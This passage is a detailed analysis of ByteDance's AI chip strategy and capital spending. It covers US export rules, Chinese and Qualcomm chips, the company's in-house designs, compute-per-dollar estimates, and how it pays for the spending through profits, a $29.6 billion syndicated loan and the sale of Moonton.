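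ByteDance's plans are good evidence for the first part of this argument. US rules barred the company from installing 36,000 B200s near Beijing, but until November it could arrange to use them in Malaysia. The disruption since then also suggests that remote access mattered. According to Reuters, the Chinese AI developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and its competitor Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Both companies have some interest in blaming the rule for delays, but it would be odd for Moonshot to exaggerate its estimate to investors and customers.

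BIS bases its case on what advanced models could do. None of this shows that rented chips have helped the Chinese military.

SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China itself, equal to about 6% of its estimate of all Chinese data-centre capacity, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Supporters of the new licences for the five countries can cite this figure, since it suggests that chips were getting past physical controls. It is weaker evidence for restricting remote use, because a company that can get smuggled chips has less need to rent them abroad.

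Critics say the restrictions cost American companies and their partners sales, and give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei instead. In the first few weeks after the rule, SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that providers or customers had delayed or cancelled. Some of that business may return if BIS grants licences, and some belongs to companies outside the US, such as Nscale. Other buyers might also take the chips while AI computing is scarce, in which case Nvidia would lose much less than the cloud companies that had expected Chinese customers.

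Tencent's and ByteDance's budget changes support the claim about substitution. In the short run, though, a shortage of factory capacity, made worse by the restrictions on TSMC and Samsung, limits how many extra chips the money can buy. The critics' argument is stronger over several years, because Chinese chipmakers with large, guaranteed orders can raise money for new factories and afford to improve their software, while Nvidia loses customers who may not come back.

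Beijing's response makes the outcome harder to predict. Days before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the US enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Beijing had kept Nvidia's H200 out of China but was now objecting to Chinese companies losing access to Nvidia chips abroad. The two positions are compatible if it wants to reserve the domestic market for Chinese chipmakers while letting companies like ByteDance use American chips elsewhere.

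## Chinese chips, the Qualcomm agreement and ByteDance's own designs

In China, ByteDance has three main substitutes for Nvidia's fastest chips: accelerators from Chinese companies, foreign chips slow enough to stay within US limits, and chips it designs itself. It is trying all three, sometimes combining them in the same deal.

### GPUs, ASICs and CPUs

A central processing unit (CPU) has a small number of powerful cores, from a handful in a laptop to a few hundred in the largest server chips. Each core can follow its own complicated set of instructions. AI servers need CPUs to prepare data and pass work to the accelerators. Servers without accelerators use CPUs to run databases, websites and the programs that AI agents call.

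A GPU has thousands of simple units that do the same operation on many numbers at once, and most of the work in a neural network is of this kind. It is also programmable, so the same GPU can switch from ranking videos to training a language model, and engineers can redesign the model without replacing the hardware.

An ASIC gives up some of that flexibility. Its designers leave out circuits the customer's models don't need and use the space for circuits the models do need. The chip can then do the same work with less silicon and less electricity, but it may run a different kind of model badly.

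The cost structure is different too. Nvidia spreads the cost of designing a GPU over all its customers and adds a large profit margin. A company that orders its own ASIC avoids much of that margin, but has to pay for the design, test production and software before it has a single useful chip. The number of chips it needs to recover that money is:

break-even number = design cost ÷ saving per chip

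Suppose the design costs $500 million, and each ASIC costs $10,000 and replaces a $20,000 GPU. The company breaks even at 50,000 chips. If it needs only 10,000, it loses $400 million, and if it needs 500,000, it saves $4.5 billion.

ByteDance could need 500,000 chips because most of its computing goes into a few models that serve hundreds of millions of people. Its engineers also know in detail what slows those models down. Jiang and colleagues found that memory speed was limiting Douyin's ranking model, but they couldn't change the chip. The designer of an ASIC could give it faster memory and less arithmetic capacity. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft already have custom chips, according to The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design*.

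The main risk is that ByteDance's models change faster than it can develop chips for them. Designing a chip and getting it into production commonly takes two years or more, and Douyin's advertising model grew from 1 billion parameters to 7 billion in less time. So ByteDance has good reason to keep buying GPUs for training and experiments even if its ASICs work well.

### Chinese suppliers

Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50–75% of their capital spending on foreign chips, according to Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025). Goldman's analysts said in November 2025 that the share was shifting towards domestic producers, but didn't say by how much.

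That range looks high for ByteDance, which set aside only 53% of its December plan for AI processors from any country. Goldman's analysts may have counted whole servers rather than just the chips, or described years when ByteDance and its competitors had less trouble buying from Nvidia.

Beijing has pressed data-centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese suppliers and has steered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent towards Huawei and Cambricon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (2026). If ByteDance applied that target to the 85 billion yuan it had planned for processors, it could spend at most 42.5 billion yuan on foreign chips, or 27% of the whole plan. This estimate is rough because the target covers data centres in China, while the budget seems to be global. If the target counts chips rather than money, ByteDance could also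 meet it more easily, by buying many cheap Chinese chips and still spending most of the budget on a smaller number of foreign ones.

ByteDance is moving toward domestic chips, as Beijing wants, but neither Feng nor Reuters gave the percentage of its budget going to domestic chips.

Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 750 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly three-quarters as many as Nvidia's H200, and its memory is about two-thirds as fast. The gap with Nvidia's newer chips is much wider. ByteDance would need about 108,000 910Cs to match the computing speed of the 36,000 Nvidia B200s planned for Malaysia, plus extra servers, cables and electricity.

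The VNET campus in Ulanqab is the best public clue to the size of ByteDance's Huawei purchases, if Epoch AI is right about whose chips are there. Huawei depends heavily on SMIC's limited manufacturing capacity, and each 910C combines two large processor dies, so it uses twice as much of that capacity as a chip with one such die. US rules also restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China.

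Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is roughly comparable to Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip with less than a third of the H200's 16-bit speed, but it is still useful for running smaller models. The US government put Cambricon on its trade blacklist in 2022, which cut it off from TSMC, so Cambricon also needs Chinese factories.

**Iluvatar CoreX and the smaller suppliers.** In June, Liu (2026) cited two sources who said ByteDance had "quietly" bought tens of thousands of AI processors at a favourable price from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company. The sources also said ByteDance was talking to other Chinese chipmakers. Analysts place Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame in the second tier alongside Iluvatar.

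The Iluvatar order could include as many chips as the Malaysian project. It almost certainly provides far less computing power, because no chip from this group comes close to a B200. The low price suggests that Iluvatar badly wanted ByteDance as a customer, and a large order would help it win other customers.

Buying from many suppliers protects ByteDance if one of them fails to deliver, but it creates a lot of work for ByteDance's engineers, who have to adapt and tune the same model for every type of chip because each supplier has its own software for running models. Adding suppliers also does little to increase total supply if they are all waiting for the same factories.

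### The Qualcomm agreement

Qualcomm, an American company best known for smartphone chips, announced in its results of 29 April 2026 that a custom-chip project with "a leading hyperscaler" (one of the largest cloud companies) was on track for first shipments later that year (Qualcomm, 2026). On that day's earnings call, an analyst asked whether the product was a CPU, an accelerator or a networking chip, but chief executive Cristiano Amon wouldn't say. The transcript records only that the customer was large and that Amon had several generations of chips in mind (Qualcomm, 2026).

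On 26 May, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm had reached a deal with ByteDance. ByteDance would buy millions of ASICs to support its AI agent software, according to *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports* (Singh, 2026). Asia Tech Review inferred that ByteDance was the unnamed customer from April. That is reasonable, but Qualcomm declined to comment on the Bloomberg story and ByteDance didn't reply (Quartz, 2026).

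Under the reported deal, Qualcomm would sell its own ASICs to ByteDance and help ByteDance get a chip it had already designed ready for mass production. The Next Web expected deliveries to increase through 2026 and 2027. The reports don't make clear how many of the "millions" of chips would be Qualcomm's and how many would be ByteDance's.

The deal sounded much less certain a month later, when Reuters' *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip design services to ByteDance* (24 June) cited four people who said the two companies were still negotiating. Three said the outcome was uncertain and that ByteDance could choose other partners. One said the talks were about video processing units, with mass production to start by the end of the year. These chips compress and convert video, which ByteDance has to do for every clip users upload.

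The two reports could describe different chips, one covered by a supply deal already agreed and another whose design was still under discussion. Or Bloomberg's sources may have called something a deal before it was final. The first explanation seems more likely given the timetable. Fabricating, packaging and testing a chip takes months after the design is complete, so a chip the two companies were only beginning to design in June could hardly have been ready to ship by December.

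### Qualcomm's later statements

Reuters published its story the day Qualcomm presented its data-centre plans to investors in New York. In a press release that day, Qualcomm (2026) named Meta as a future customer for its server CPUs and didn't mention ByteDance. According to a summary by Dolphin Research, Qualcomm told investors that it had two custom-chip customers and expected more than $1 billion from each in fiscal 2027, which starts in October 2026.

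Counterpoint Research's *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap at Investor Day 2026* (2026) went further, stating that Qualcomm had announced after the event that ByteDance would buy large volumes of its standard, export-compliant chips. This is hard to reconcile with Qualcomm's own statements. On its July earnings call, the company still described its two custom-chip customers only as global hyperscalers. Of the standard accelerators it presented in June, the AI250 will reach customers as samples only in mid-2027 and the AI300 in 2028. Counterpoint may have repeated Bloomberg's report as if Qualcomm had confirmed it.

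On the July call, Qualcomm (2026) said it had purchase orders from both custom-chip customers, had started producing wafers and expected revenue from both in the December quarter. If ByteDance is one of these customers, the uncertainty that Reuters described in June either ended within five weeks or concerned another chip.

In September, Qualcomm announced that it would work with Amazon on AI data centres over several product generations. Amazon may therefore be one of the two customers, and ByteDance could be the other. On 4 November, Qualcomm kept its target of $5 billion in data-centre revenue for fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). That was two weeks before the new US rules took effect, so the unchanged target is weak evidence of how they affected the ByteDance order.

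### What "millions of chips" would cost

Qualcomm's revenue targets give a rough limit on the price. This estimate assumes that ByteDance is one of the two customers and receives two million chips in fiscal 2027, the smallest number that counts as "millions". The other custom-chip customer accounts for more than $1 billion of the total data-centre target of $5 billion, so ByteDance would pay less than $4 billion, or under $2,000 per chip. If it paid only slightly more than $1 billion, each chip would cost about $500.

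Either price is far below the $20,000 that ByteDance expected to pay for an H200. The price could be higher if the two million chips arrived over several years, but they would still probably be small, cheap chips. They could be video processing units or simple accelerators for small models, but the price is too low for competitors to Nvidia's best GPUs.

The deal also can't explain much of the gap between ByteDance's 200 billion yuan budget and the $70 billion under discussion, although Bloomberg reported the two stories a day apart. If ByteDance spent $1 billion evenly over Qualcomm's fiscal year, about $250 million would fall in calendar 2026, less than 1% of the budget. If it spent $4 billion, the share would be about 3%.

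### Staying within the US limits

The Qualcomm deal depends on selling chips that don't need a US licence. The TPP limit of 4,800 restricts these chips to just under 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 30% of the H200's speed. Two million chips at that limit could do as much raw arithmetic as about 600,000 H200s, but their likely price suggests they are a good deal slower than the limit allows.

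The main US export threshold limits a chip's arithmetic speed, but serving a model often depends more on memory speed, so a chip with slow arithmetic can still run models well. Qualcomm designed its AI250 for faster memory access by bonding memory directly to the processor. It projects 133 terabytes a second of effective memory bandwidth per card, against 4.8 for the H200, though "effective" bandwidth may not be directly comparable with the figure for a GPU. Amon told Nikkei Asia that Qualcomm has versions of all its data-centre products that comply with the export rules, according to Tom's Hardware.

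Nvidia tried the same approach with the H20, a chip with modest computing power and fast memory that it built for China. In April 2025, Washington began requiring a licence for it anyway because of its memory and interconnect speeds. By late that year, sales had fallen to about $50 million. A Qualcomm chip with unusually fast memory could face the same restriction.

Manufacturing is another weak point. According to Quartz, Bloomberg named TSMC as an example of a company that could legally make the chips if they stayed under the performance limits. TSMC is the most likely manufacturer, but neither Qualcomm nor ByteDance has confirmed it. Neither company has published the chips' speed, memory, size or manufacturing process, so outsiders can't check whether the chips meet the limits.

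Since November, staying under the limits may not be enough, because the new manufacturing rules are stricter for chips from Chinese designers. Approval is presumably easier for the chips in the deal that Qualcomm designs, since Qualcomm is American. But a chip that ByteDance designed and Qualcomm prepares for production is much closer to the kind of order that TSMC has been suspending.

Beijing could object too. The chips would be American, and the government wants companies to buy from Huawei and Cambricon. China's market regulator also opened an antitrust investigation into Qualcomm in October 2025. The Next Web argued that ByteDance could defend the purchase at home as a workaround, because the chips fall well short of Nvidia's best.

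### ByteDance's accelerator

ByteDance has been working on its own AI chip for at least two years. In June 2024 it was discussing a custom accelerator with the American chip company Broadcom, and TSMC would have manufactured it, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2026 it held talks with Samsung about its own AI chip, according to a summary in Ground News' *Qualcomm Strikes AI Chip Deal with TikTok Owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News Reports*. By May, Bloomberg's sources said ByteDance had finished an in-house design, which Qualcomm would help bring to production. Reuters had also reported that ByteDance was developing a chip for inference.

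These partners could all be part of the same programme. Broadcom and Qualcomm supply design expertise and ready-made circuits, while TSMC and Samsung run factories. Samsung also makes HBM, so a single agreement with it could cover both the processor and its memory. But the named partners may equally have changed because earlier arrangements fell through. Moving the work from TSMC to Samsung would not avoid the US rules.

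ByteDance has never publicly disclosed its progress in chip design. Its managers plan to spend more on chips the company designs itself in the 2027 budget, which is the clearest sign that they expect results. Some of that money will probably go to engineers' pay and so not count as capex.

### A CPU for agents

ByteDance is also designing a server CPU. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company aimed to finish the design by early 2027 and start mass production in the second half of that year. ByteDance had been using an early version since late 2025, and one source said the company could bring the date forward because demand was urgent.

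The urgency comes from agents, which rely on CPUs to run most of their searches, code and other programs. Amon told analysts in April that coordinating agents is "predominantly CPU bound". Qualcomm is about to sell server CPUs, so he has a reason to stress this, but ByteDance's decision to design a second CPU suggests that its engineers see the same need.

Qualcomm is helping with the design and access to factory capacity. Chip factories allot production months ahead and tend to favour large, regular customers. Qualcomm orders enormous numbers of phone chips, so it can probably get production slots that a newcomer like ByteDance can't. But Qualcomm told investors in July that it was short of supply itself, so it may not have many slots to spare.

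A week after Chen's article, *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) described an AI accelerator that would rival Nvidia's and be ready within months. This is likely the same chip as Chen's CPU, since both articles mention Qualcomm's help with factory capacity. If so, "escape" is the wrong word, because a CPU would replace processors from companies like Intel and AMD, and ByteDance would still need accelerators to run its models.

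The US manufacturing rules could also affect the CPU, because they cover more than accelerators, and large server CPUs can exceed the 35-billion-transistor limit. ByteDance would then have to show in some other way that its CPU isn't an AI chip.

### Computing per dollar

ByteDance's choice between these chips depends partly on how much computing each provides per dollar. Neither Qualcomm nor ByteDance has published prices for their chips, but the H200 and B200 have public specifications and reported prices. The table uses the $20,000 that ByteDance reportedly expected to pay for an H200 and the $46,000 per B200 implied by Nscale's loan.

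| | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price | $20,000 | $46,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 4,500 trillion |
| Operations per second for each $1,000 | 99 trillion | 98 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Bandwidth for each $1,000 | 240 | 174 |

The H200 and B200 provide almost the same computing power per dollar. The older H200 provides 38% more memory bandwidth per dollar, so it could be the better buy for serving models limited by memory bandwidth. But the B200's price probably includes part of the server and network, because lenders usually finance working systems. If the B200 chip alone cost $35,000, it would do 129 trillion operations per second per $1,000, 30% more than the H200.

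By the same arithmetic, an export-compliant chip running at just under 600 trillion operations a second would have to cost no more than about $6,100 to match the H200's computing per dollar. If Qualcomm's chips ran at that speed and cost $2,000, they would provide three times as much computing per dollar as the H200, which is another reason to suspect that they are slower.

Including electricity puts the B200 slightly ahead of the H200. An H200 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years at full power would cost about $1,800 for the H200 and $2,600 for the B200. Adding this to the prices in the table gives 93 trillion operations per $1,000 for the B200 and 91 trillion for the H200. Power matters more when a data centre has a fixed supply, because the B200 does about 60% more arithmetic per watt.

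Faster chips also need less networking equipment. About 44,000 B200s can match 100,000 H200s, with fewer servers, cables and switches. Most Chinese accelerators, even cheap ones, are therefore at a disadvantage when ByteDance wants to train a single model on thousands of them.

Software can matter more than any of this, as Zhu and colleagues' tenfold gain in utilisation showed. If ByteDance's engineers could reach 45% utilisation on an Nvidia GPU but only 30% on a less familiar chip, that chip would have to cost a third less per theoretical operation to break even. ByteDance's large engineering teams can close some of that gap, but they would have to repeat the work for each new supplier.

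The cost of chips that ByteDance designs itself also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer costs $10,000 and has room for 60 large chips. If 80% of them work, each working chip costs about $208 to fabricate, before memory and packaging. If only 20% work, each costs about $833, and the factory needs four times as many wafers to fill the same order. An Nvidia customer pays a set price whatever the yield, but a company that buys wafers for its own design may have to pay for the chips that fail.

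## How ByteDance pays for it

In May, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance would "underwrite much of that spending" with the roughly $50 billion of profit it had earned in 2025. That figure dates from December 2025, when it was still a forecast. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) cited unnamed people who said the company had made about $40 billion in the first three quarters and was heading for $50 billion.

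### Profit and cash

Profit isn't the same as money in the bank, partly because of depreciation. Two sums lead from profit to the cash a company has left:

cash from operations = profit + depreciation and other charges that take no cash − extra cash tied up in stock, prepayments and unpaid bills

free cash flow = cash from operations − capex

ByteDance spent about $25 billion of its $50 billion in 2025 cash on that year's capital spending, so it couldn't put the whole amount towards 2026. A company can also use free cash flow to repay loans, buy back shares or save.

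The table gives rough estimates in billions of dollars. The 2026 profit figure is double the $20 billion that The Information reported for the first half. The estimates are based on a five-year equipment life and exclude cash tied up in inventory and prepayments, for which ByteDance publishes no figures.

| | 2025 | 2026, if capex is $30 billion | 2026, if capex is $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
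| Profit | 50 | 40 | 36 |
| Depreciation | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Cash from operations | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Capex | 25 | 30 | 70 |
| Free cash flow | 30 | 20 | −20 |

The larger outlay lowers profit by $4 billion in the first year but doesn't change cash from operations, because depreciation takes no cash.

On these numbers, ByteDance could pay for Feng's budget out of one year's earnings and have about $20 billion left. A $70 billion outlay would leave it $20 billion short. If the company kept the $30 billion left over from 2025, it could cover that gap without borrowing, but it may have spent some of that money on buying back shares or repaying debt. So "much of that spending" is about right, although most of the money would come from ByteDance's 2026 earnings.

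### What $70 billion does to later profits

Suppose ByteDance spent $60 billion of the $70 billion on servers and networks that last five years, and $10 billion on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. Annual depreciation would be:

($60 billion ÷ 5) + ($10 billion ÷ 20) = $12.5 billion

That charge is nearly a third of a $40 billion profit, before any tax saving. The share for buildings is probably high, but changing it makes little difference. The life of the servers matters much more. If newer chips made them obsolete after three years, the charge would be $20.5 billion a year.

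Each year's purchases also add to the depreciation charges from earlier years. If ByteDance spent another $100 billion in 2027 in the same proportions, depreciation on the two years' purchases would reach about $30 billion a year by 2028. ByteDance could afford that if the new servers brought in enough extra profit, but in the first half of 2026 its profit fell even though its revenue grew by nearly $28 billion.

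### Did profit fall by 70% in 2025?

In April 2026, a month before Bloomberg repeated the $50 billion figure, Chinese media reported that ByteDance's net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025. In *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, Yang cited one person familiar with the matter, who blamed heavy spending on chips, models and computing in the second half of the year. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, ByteDance made $33 billion in 2024, so a fall of that size would leave about $9 billion. Bloomberg's figure is more than five times as large.

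AI equipment can't explain a fall of $24 billion. Even if ByteDance had bought all $25 billion of its 2025 equipment on 1 January, the extra depreciation would have been only about $5 billion. Salaries and rented chips would add to that, but revenue was also growing, by about 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad.

Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin, disputed the reports in a public post. According to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*, Li said that the profit figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) and included changes in the cost of preferred stock and options as well as new investment. He said that without those changes, revenue and profit had both grown. Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reports a stronger claim from Li, that the drop was mainly due to the two accounting items.

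Preferred stock can have this effect because investors in private companies often hold shares that they can convert into ordinary ones or, in some circumstances, make the company buy back. IFRS can treat these shares as a debt that the company must revalue regularly. When the company becomes more valuable, the debt grows, and the increase counts as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. If ByteDance's preferred shares were worth $100 billion at the start of a year and rose by 40%, it would record a $40 billion loss. For this reason, the phone maker Xiaomi reported a loss of about 44 billion yuan for 2017, shortly before it listed its shares, even though its ordinary business was profitable.

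Stock options and similar staff awards can also cost a company more as its value rises. CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026) describes a plan that gives people working on ByteDance's large models virtual shares in Doubao. ByteDance granted the shares at $10 and priced them at $13.08 in its first buyback. If it has to pay staff the current price, each price rise adds to its costs.

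The $9 billion is therefore an IFRS net profit. Bloomberg didn't say which measure its sources used, but that measure probably excluded these items. That would fit Li's statement that profit grew excluding them, and would explain why Bloomberg's sources were still using $50 billion in May, after the argument over the 70% fall. Alternatively, the December figure may have been an ordinary net profit, followed by a very large revaluation in the fourth quarter. No published source reconciles the two figures or gives the size of either accounting item.

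Alibaba had a smaller version of the same problem in its results for the third quarter of 2026. Its net profit rose 213% from a year earlier, mostly because of investment gains, but only 92% without them, according to 东方财富网's *从最新季报看互联网大厂AI转型现状* (2026).

The larger figure is more useful for understanding how ByteDance pays for servers. Revaluing preferred stock uses no cash, so the charge is added back when calculating cash from operations. But staff share awards use cash if ByteDance buys the shares back.

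### The first half of 2026

ByteDance's revenue rose about 30% to $120 billion in the first half of 2026, while net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026), citing The Information. The net margin was therefore about 16.7%, compared with 26% in 2023 and 21% in 2024 as reported by 凤凰网科技.

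These figures imply that ByteDance's costs rose by $28 billion to $30 billion, or about 40%, from the first half of 2025. Depreciation on new equipment was probably about a tenth of that increase. Depreciated over five years, the equipment ByteDance bought in 2025 would have added about $1.9 billion, and its purchases in 2026 less than $2 billion more. The rest must be other costs, such as salaries, rented computing, marketing and delivering goods for TikTok Shop. The Information's sources linked the lower profit to AI, and they may be right, but servers that ByteDance owns can't yet account for most of the drop.

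The half-year figure is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. A single-digit fall to $20 billion means that ByteDance made between $20 billion and $22 billion in the first half of 2025. If it had made $40 billion by the end of September, as Bloomberg reported, it would have earned $18 billion to $20 billion in the third quarter, almost as much as in the previous six months, and only about $10 billion in the fourth. A one-off gain could have produced that pattern, or the two news organisations may have been using different measures of profit. Comparing $50 billion for 2025 with twice $20 billion for 2026 could therefore exaggerate the decline.

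### The $29.6 billion loan

In June, ByteDance asked banks for a three-year loan of about $20 billion, with an option to extend it to five years, according to *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reports that banks offered more than $30 billion and the company borrowed $29.6 billion. Among Asia's dollar loans in 2026, only a $40 billion loan to the Japanese investment company SoftBank was larger.

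TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reported on 4 September that banks were still confirming their shares of the loan. Twenty-eight banks signed the agreement soon afterwards, according to now財經's *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*, which cites Bloomberg. Fifteen Chinese lenders promised $18.9 billion, or 64% of the total, including $3 billion from ICBC and $2.5 billion from Bank of China. HSBC, one of the largest foreign lenders in the group, promised $1.5 billion.

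The interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark based on the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government bonds. ByteDance's previous offshore loan cost 0.85 points above SOFR, according to 丁. On $29.6 billion, the lower margin saves about $50 million a year. If SOFR were 4%, the interest would be roughly $1.4 billion a year, which is small for a company making $40 billion.

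The low rate suggests banks had few doubts about ByteDance's ability to repay. But they were also short of other business, because Asia's loan market had just come through its weakest first half in 16 years.

ByteDance said the loan was for general corporate purposes, which does not commit it to any specific use. News reports connected the loan with AI, and it would cover the $20 billion shortfall if ByteDance spent $70 billion. ByteDance could also use it to refinance old debt. If it repaid all of the $10.8 billion it borrowed in 2024, only about $19 billion of the loan would be new money.

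ByteDance may also have needed dollars. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, according to 虎嗅网, well below the cost of a dollar loan at these rates. ByteDance could presumably borrow yuan on similar terms, but Chinese companies need official approval to move large sums abroad, and much of its planned equipment is for Thailand, Brazil and Europe. A dollar loan from outside China avoids the need for that approval. The loan is only weak evidence that ByteDance adopted the $70 billion proposal, because its overseas projects could need the money under either budget.

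The loan is due in 2029, or in 2031 if ByteDance extends it. Servers bought in late 2026 would still have about two years of use left in 2029, so ByteDance would have to repay the loan before the servers had brought in all their income, or borrow again.

### Selling Moonton

ByteDance is also raising money by selling businesses it no longer considers central. In March 2026, the Saudi company Savvy Games Group agreed to buy all of Moonton, the Shanghai studio behind the mobile game *Mobile Legends*, for more than $6 billion. CnTechPost describes the sale as a way to recover money and offset rising chip prices.

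Selling Moonton for $6 billion would pay for about ten weeks of capital spending at $30 billion a year, or one month at $70 billion. The sale brings in cash only once, and ByteDance gives up the studio's future profits. It could also raise ByteDance's reported profit for 2026, because any amount above Moonton's book value counts as profit. Dongchedi, a car-information platform that ByteDance separated from the company in 2023, raised far less, about $600 million, from investors the following year.

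### Is money a tighter limit than chips?

A Rhodium Group report argued in September that China's AI companies face limits on finance as well as on the chips they can buy. Logan Wright, who wrote the report with Endeavour Tian, later told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run, as Stan reported.

Tian and Wright's sample consists of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei and three state telecom companies; the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax; and four data-centre operators. Rhodium describes all thirteen as listed companies, although Huawei isn't listed. Tian and Wright expect China to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026. They compare this with the annual revenue of all Chinese AI models, which is about $10.7 billion, or less than 8% of the spending.

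The large internet companies cover the rest with profits from shopping, games and advertising, but these depend on Chinese households, whose spending is slowing. Smaller developers sell shares, which works while investors are enthusiastic. China's STAR 50 index of technology shares had fallen 43% between late July and Stan's report in November. Tian and Wright expect government money to keep going mainly to chips rather than to model developers.

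The 8% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it compares one year's revenue with the cost of equipment that will last several years. Spread over five years, $139 billion of equipment costs about $28 billion a year, and $10.7 billion in revenue covers 38% of that. The shortfall is still large, particularly since the revenue also has to pay for electricity and engineers.

It also leaves out money that companies earn indirectly from AI, which doesn't count as revenue from AI models. Tencent's advertising revenue rose 22% in the second quarter of 2026, to 43.6 billion yuan, and the company attributed much of the increase to AI.

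**ByteDance's advertising.** This omission matters even more for ByteDance. Rhodium put ByteDance's AI revenue at about $4 billion a year, the most of any Chinese company, according to 虎嗅网. That is 13% of a $30 billion budget and less than 6% of $70 billion. Very little of it comes from the Doubao chatbot, which has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions.

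Douyin earns an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising, a thousand times as much. That is about 365 billion yuan ($54 billion) a year, and a 7.4% increase would bring in as much as all of ByteDance's AI models do. The ranking systems that choose the advertisements run on the same kinds of chips as those models. Zhu and colleagues' larger ranking model made advertisements more valuable, so part of the spending on servers could pay for itself through advertising, without subscription revenue.

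TikTok's revenue abroad also makes ByteDance less dependent on Chinese households than its rivals are. But Li conceded that growth in Douyin's shopping business slowed in 2025 and that the operating margin slipped in the second half.

The combined free cash flow of ByteDance's rivals Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. All three companies had negative free cash flow in the second quarter, for the first time on record, according to Everlyn and colleagues. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects cash flow to fall sharply through 2027, though it considers borrowing disciplined so far, according to Caixin's *Chinese cloud firms AI spending to trail US peers* (2026).

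The listed companies have been raising money in other ways. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares in August and promised to put all the proceeds into AI and cloud infrastructure. Tencent issued nearly $4.7 billion of bonds in June, its largest sale since 2020, partly to refinance older debt. ByteDance is unlisted, so it can only sell shares privately. A bank loan lets it disclose less about its finances than a public bond would.

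If ByteDance spent only about $30 billion, it would be in a much better position than these three, with positive free cash flow and a large loan in hand. At $70 billion, it would probably spend more than it earns, as they do.

Rhodium's argument applies only weakly to ByteDance in 2026. Banks offered the company more than it first asked for, at a lower margin over the benchmark than in 2024, while it still couldn't count on getting the chips it wanted. Tian and Wright wrote when chip supply seemed to be improving, and they expected shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China from August to add to spending in the second half. If those shipments were large, Beijing's import policy caused fewer of ByteDance's chip problems than the lack of later Reuters reports on deliveries suggests. But in November, the US restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

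ByteDance would depend more on outside financing in 2027 if it spent the $100 billion it has discussed. If cash from operations stayed near $50 billion, it would be $50 billion short, about 1.7 times the September loan. Banks might lend that much once, but ByteDance's AI products or advertising would then need to earn much more before it could do the same in 2028.

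## How ByteDance compares with the other large cloud companies

On 6 May 2026, TrendForce estimated that the combined capital expenditure of nine large cloud companies, including ByteDance, would be about $830 billion that year, 79% more than in 2025. TrendForce didn't publish the amount it had assumed for ByteDance, but its other figures narrow the possible range.

### What TrendForce assumed for ByteDance

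The other eight companies are Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. TrendForce expected AWS to spend more than $230 billion, Microsoft $190 billion, Google $180–190 billion and Meta $125–145 billion. Those four come to $725–755 billion, which leaves $75–105 billion of the nine-company total for Oracle and the four Chinese companies, including ByteDance.

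If ByteDance took $70 billion of that, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would have only $5–35 billion between them for the whole year. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu went on to spend $20 billion in the second quarter alone, and Oracle also needs a large share because it is building data centres for OpenAI. If Oracle took $50 billion, the four Chinese companies would have $25–55 billion. ByteDance's December plan of 160 billion yuan ($23.5 billion) fits into that range fairly easily and Feng's $30 billion fits near the top of it, but $70 billion doesn't fit.

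The timing also suggests that TrendForce used a smaller figure for ByteDance, since it published its estimate three days before Feng's report and three weeks before Bloomberg's. The $830 billion total almost certainly includes much less than $70 billion for ByteDance, so dividing $70 billion by $830 billion would give the wrong share. Replacing $23.5 billion with $70 billion would raise the total to about $877 billion.

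An earlier estimate allows a rough check. In February, TrendForce's *Combined CapEx of Top Eight CSPs to Exceed $710 Billion in 2026* (2026) covered the same companies without ByteDance, and TrendForce put their growth at 61%. Dividing each total by its growth gives the spending it implies for 2025:

eight companies: $710 billion ÷ 1.61 = $441 billion

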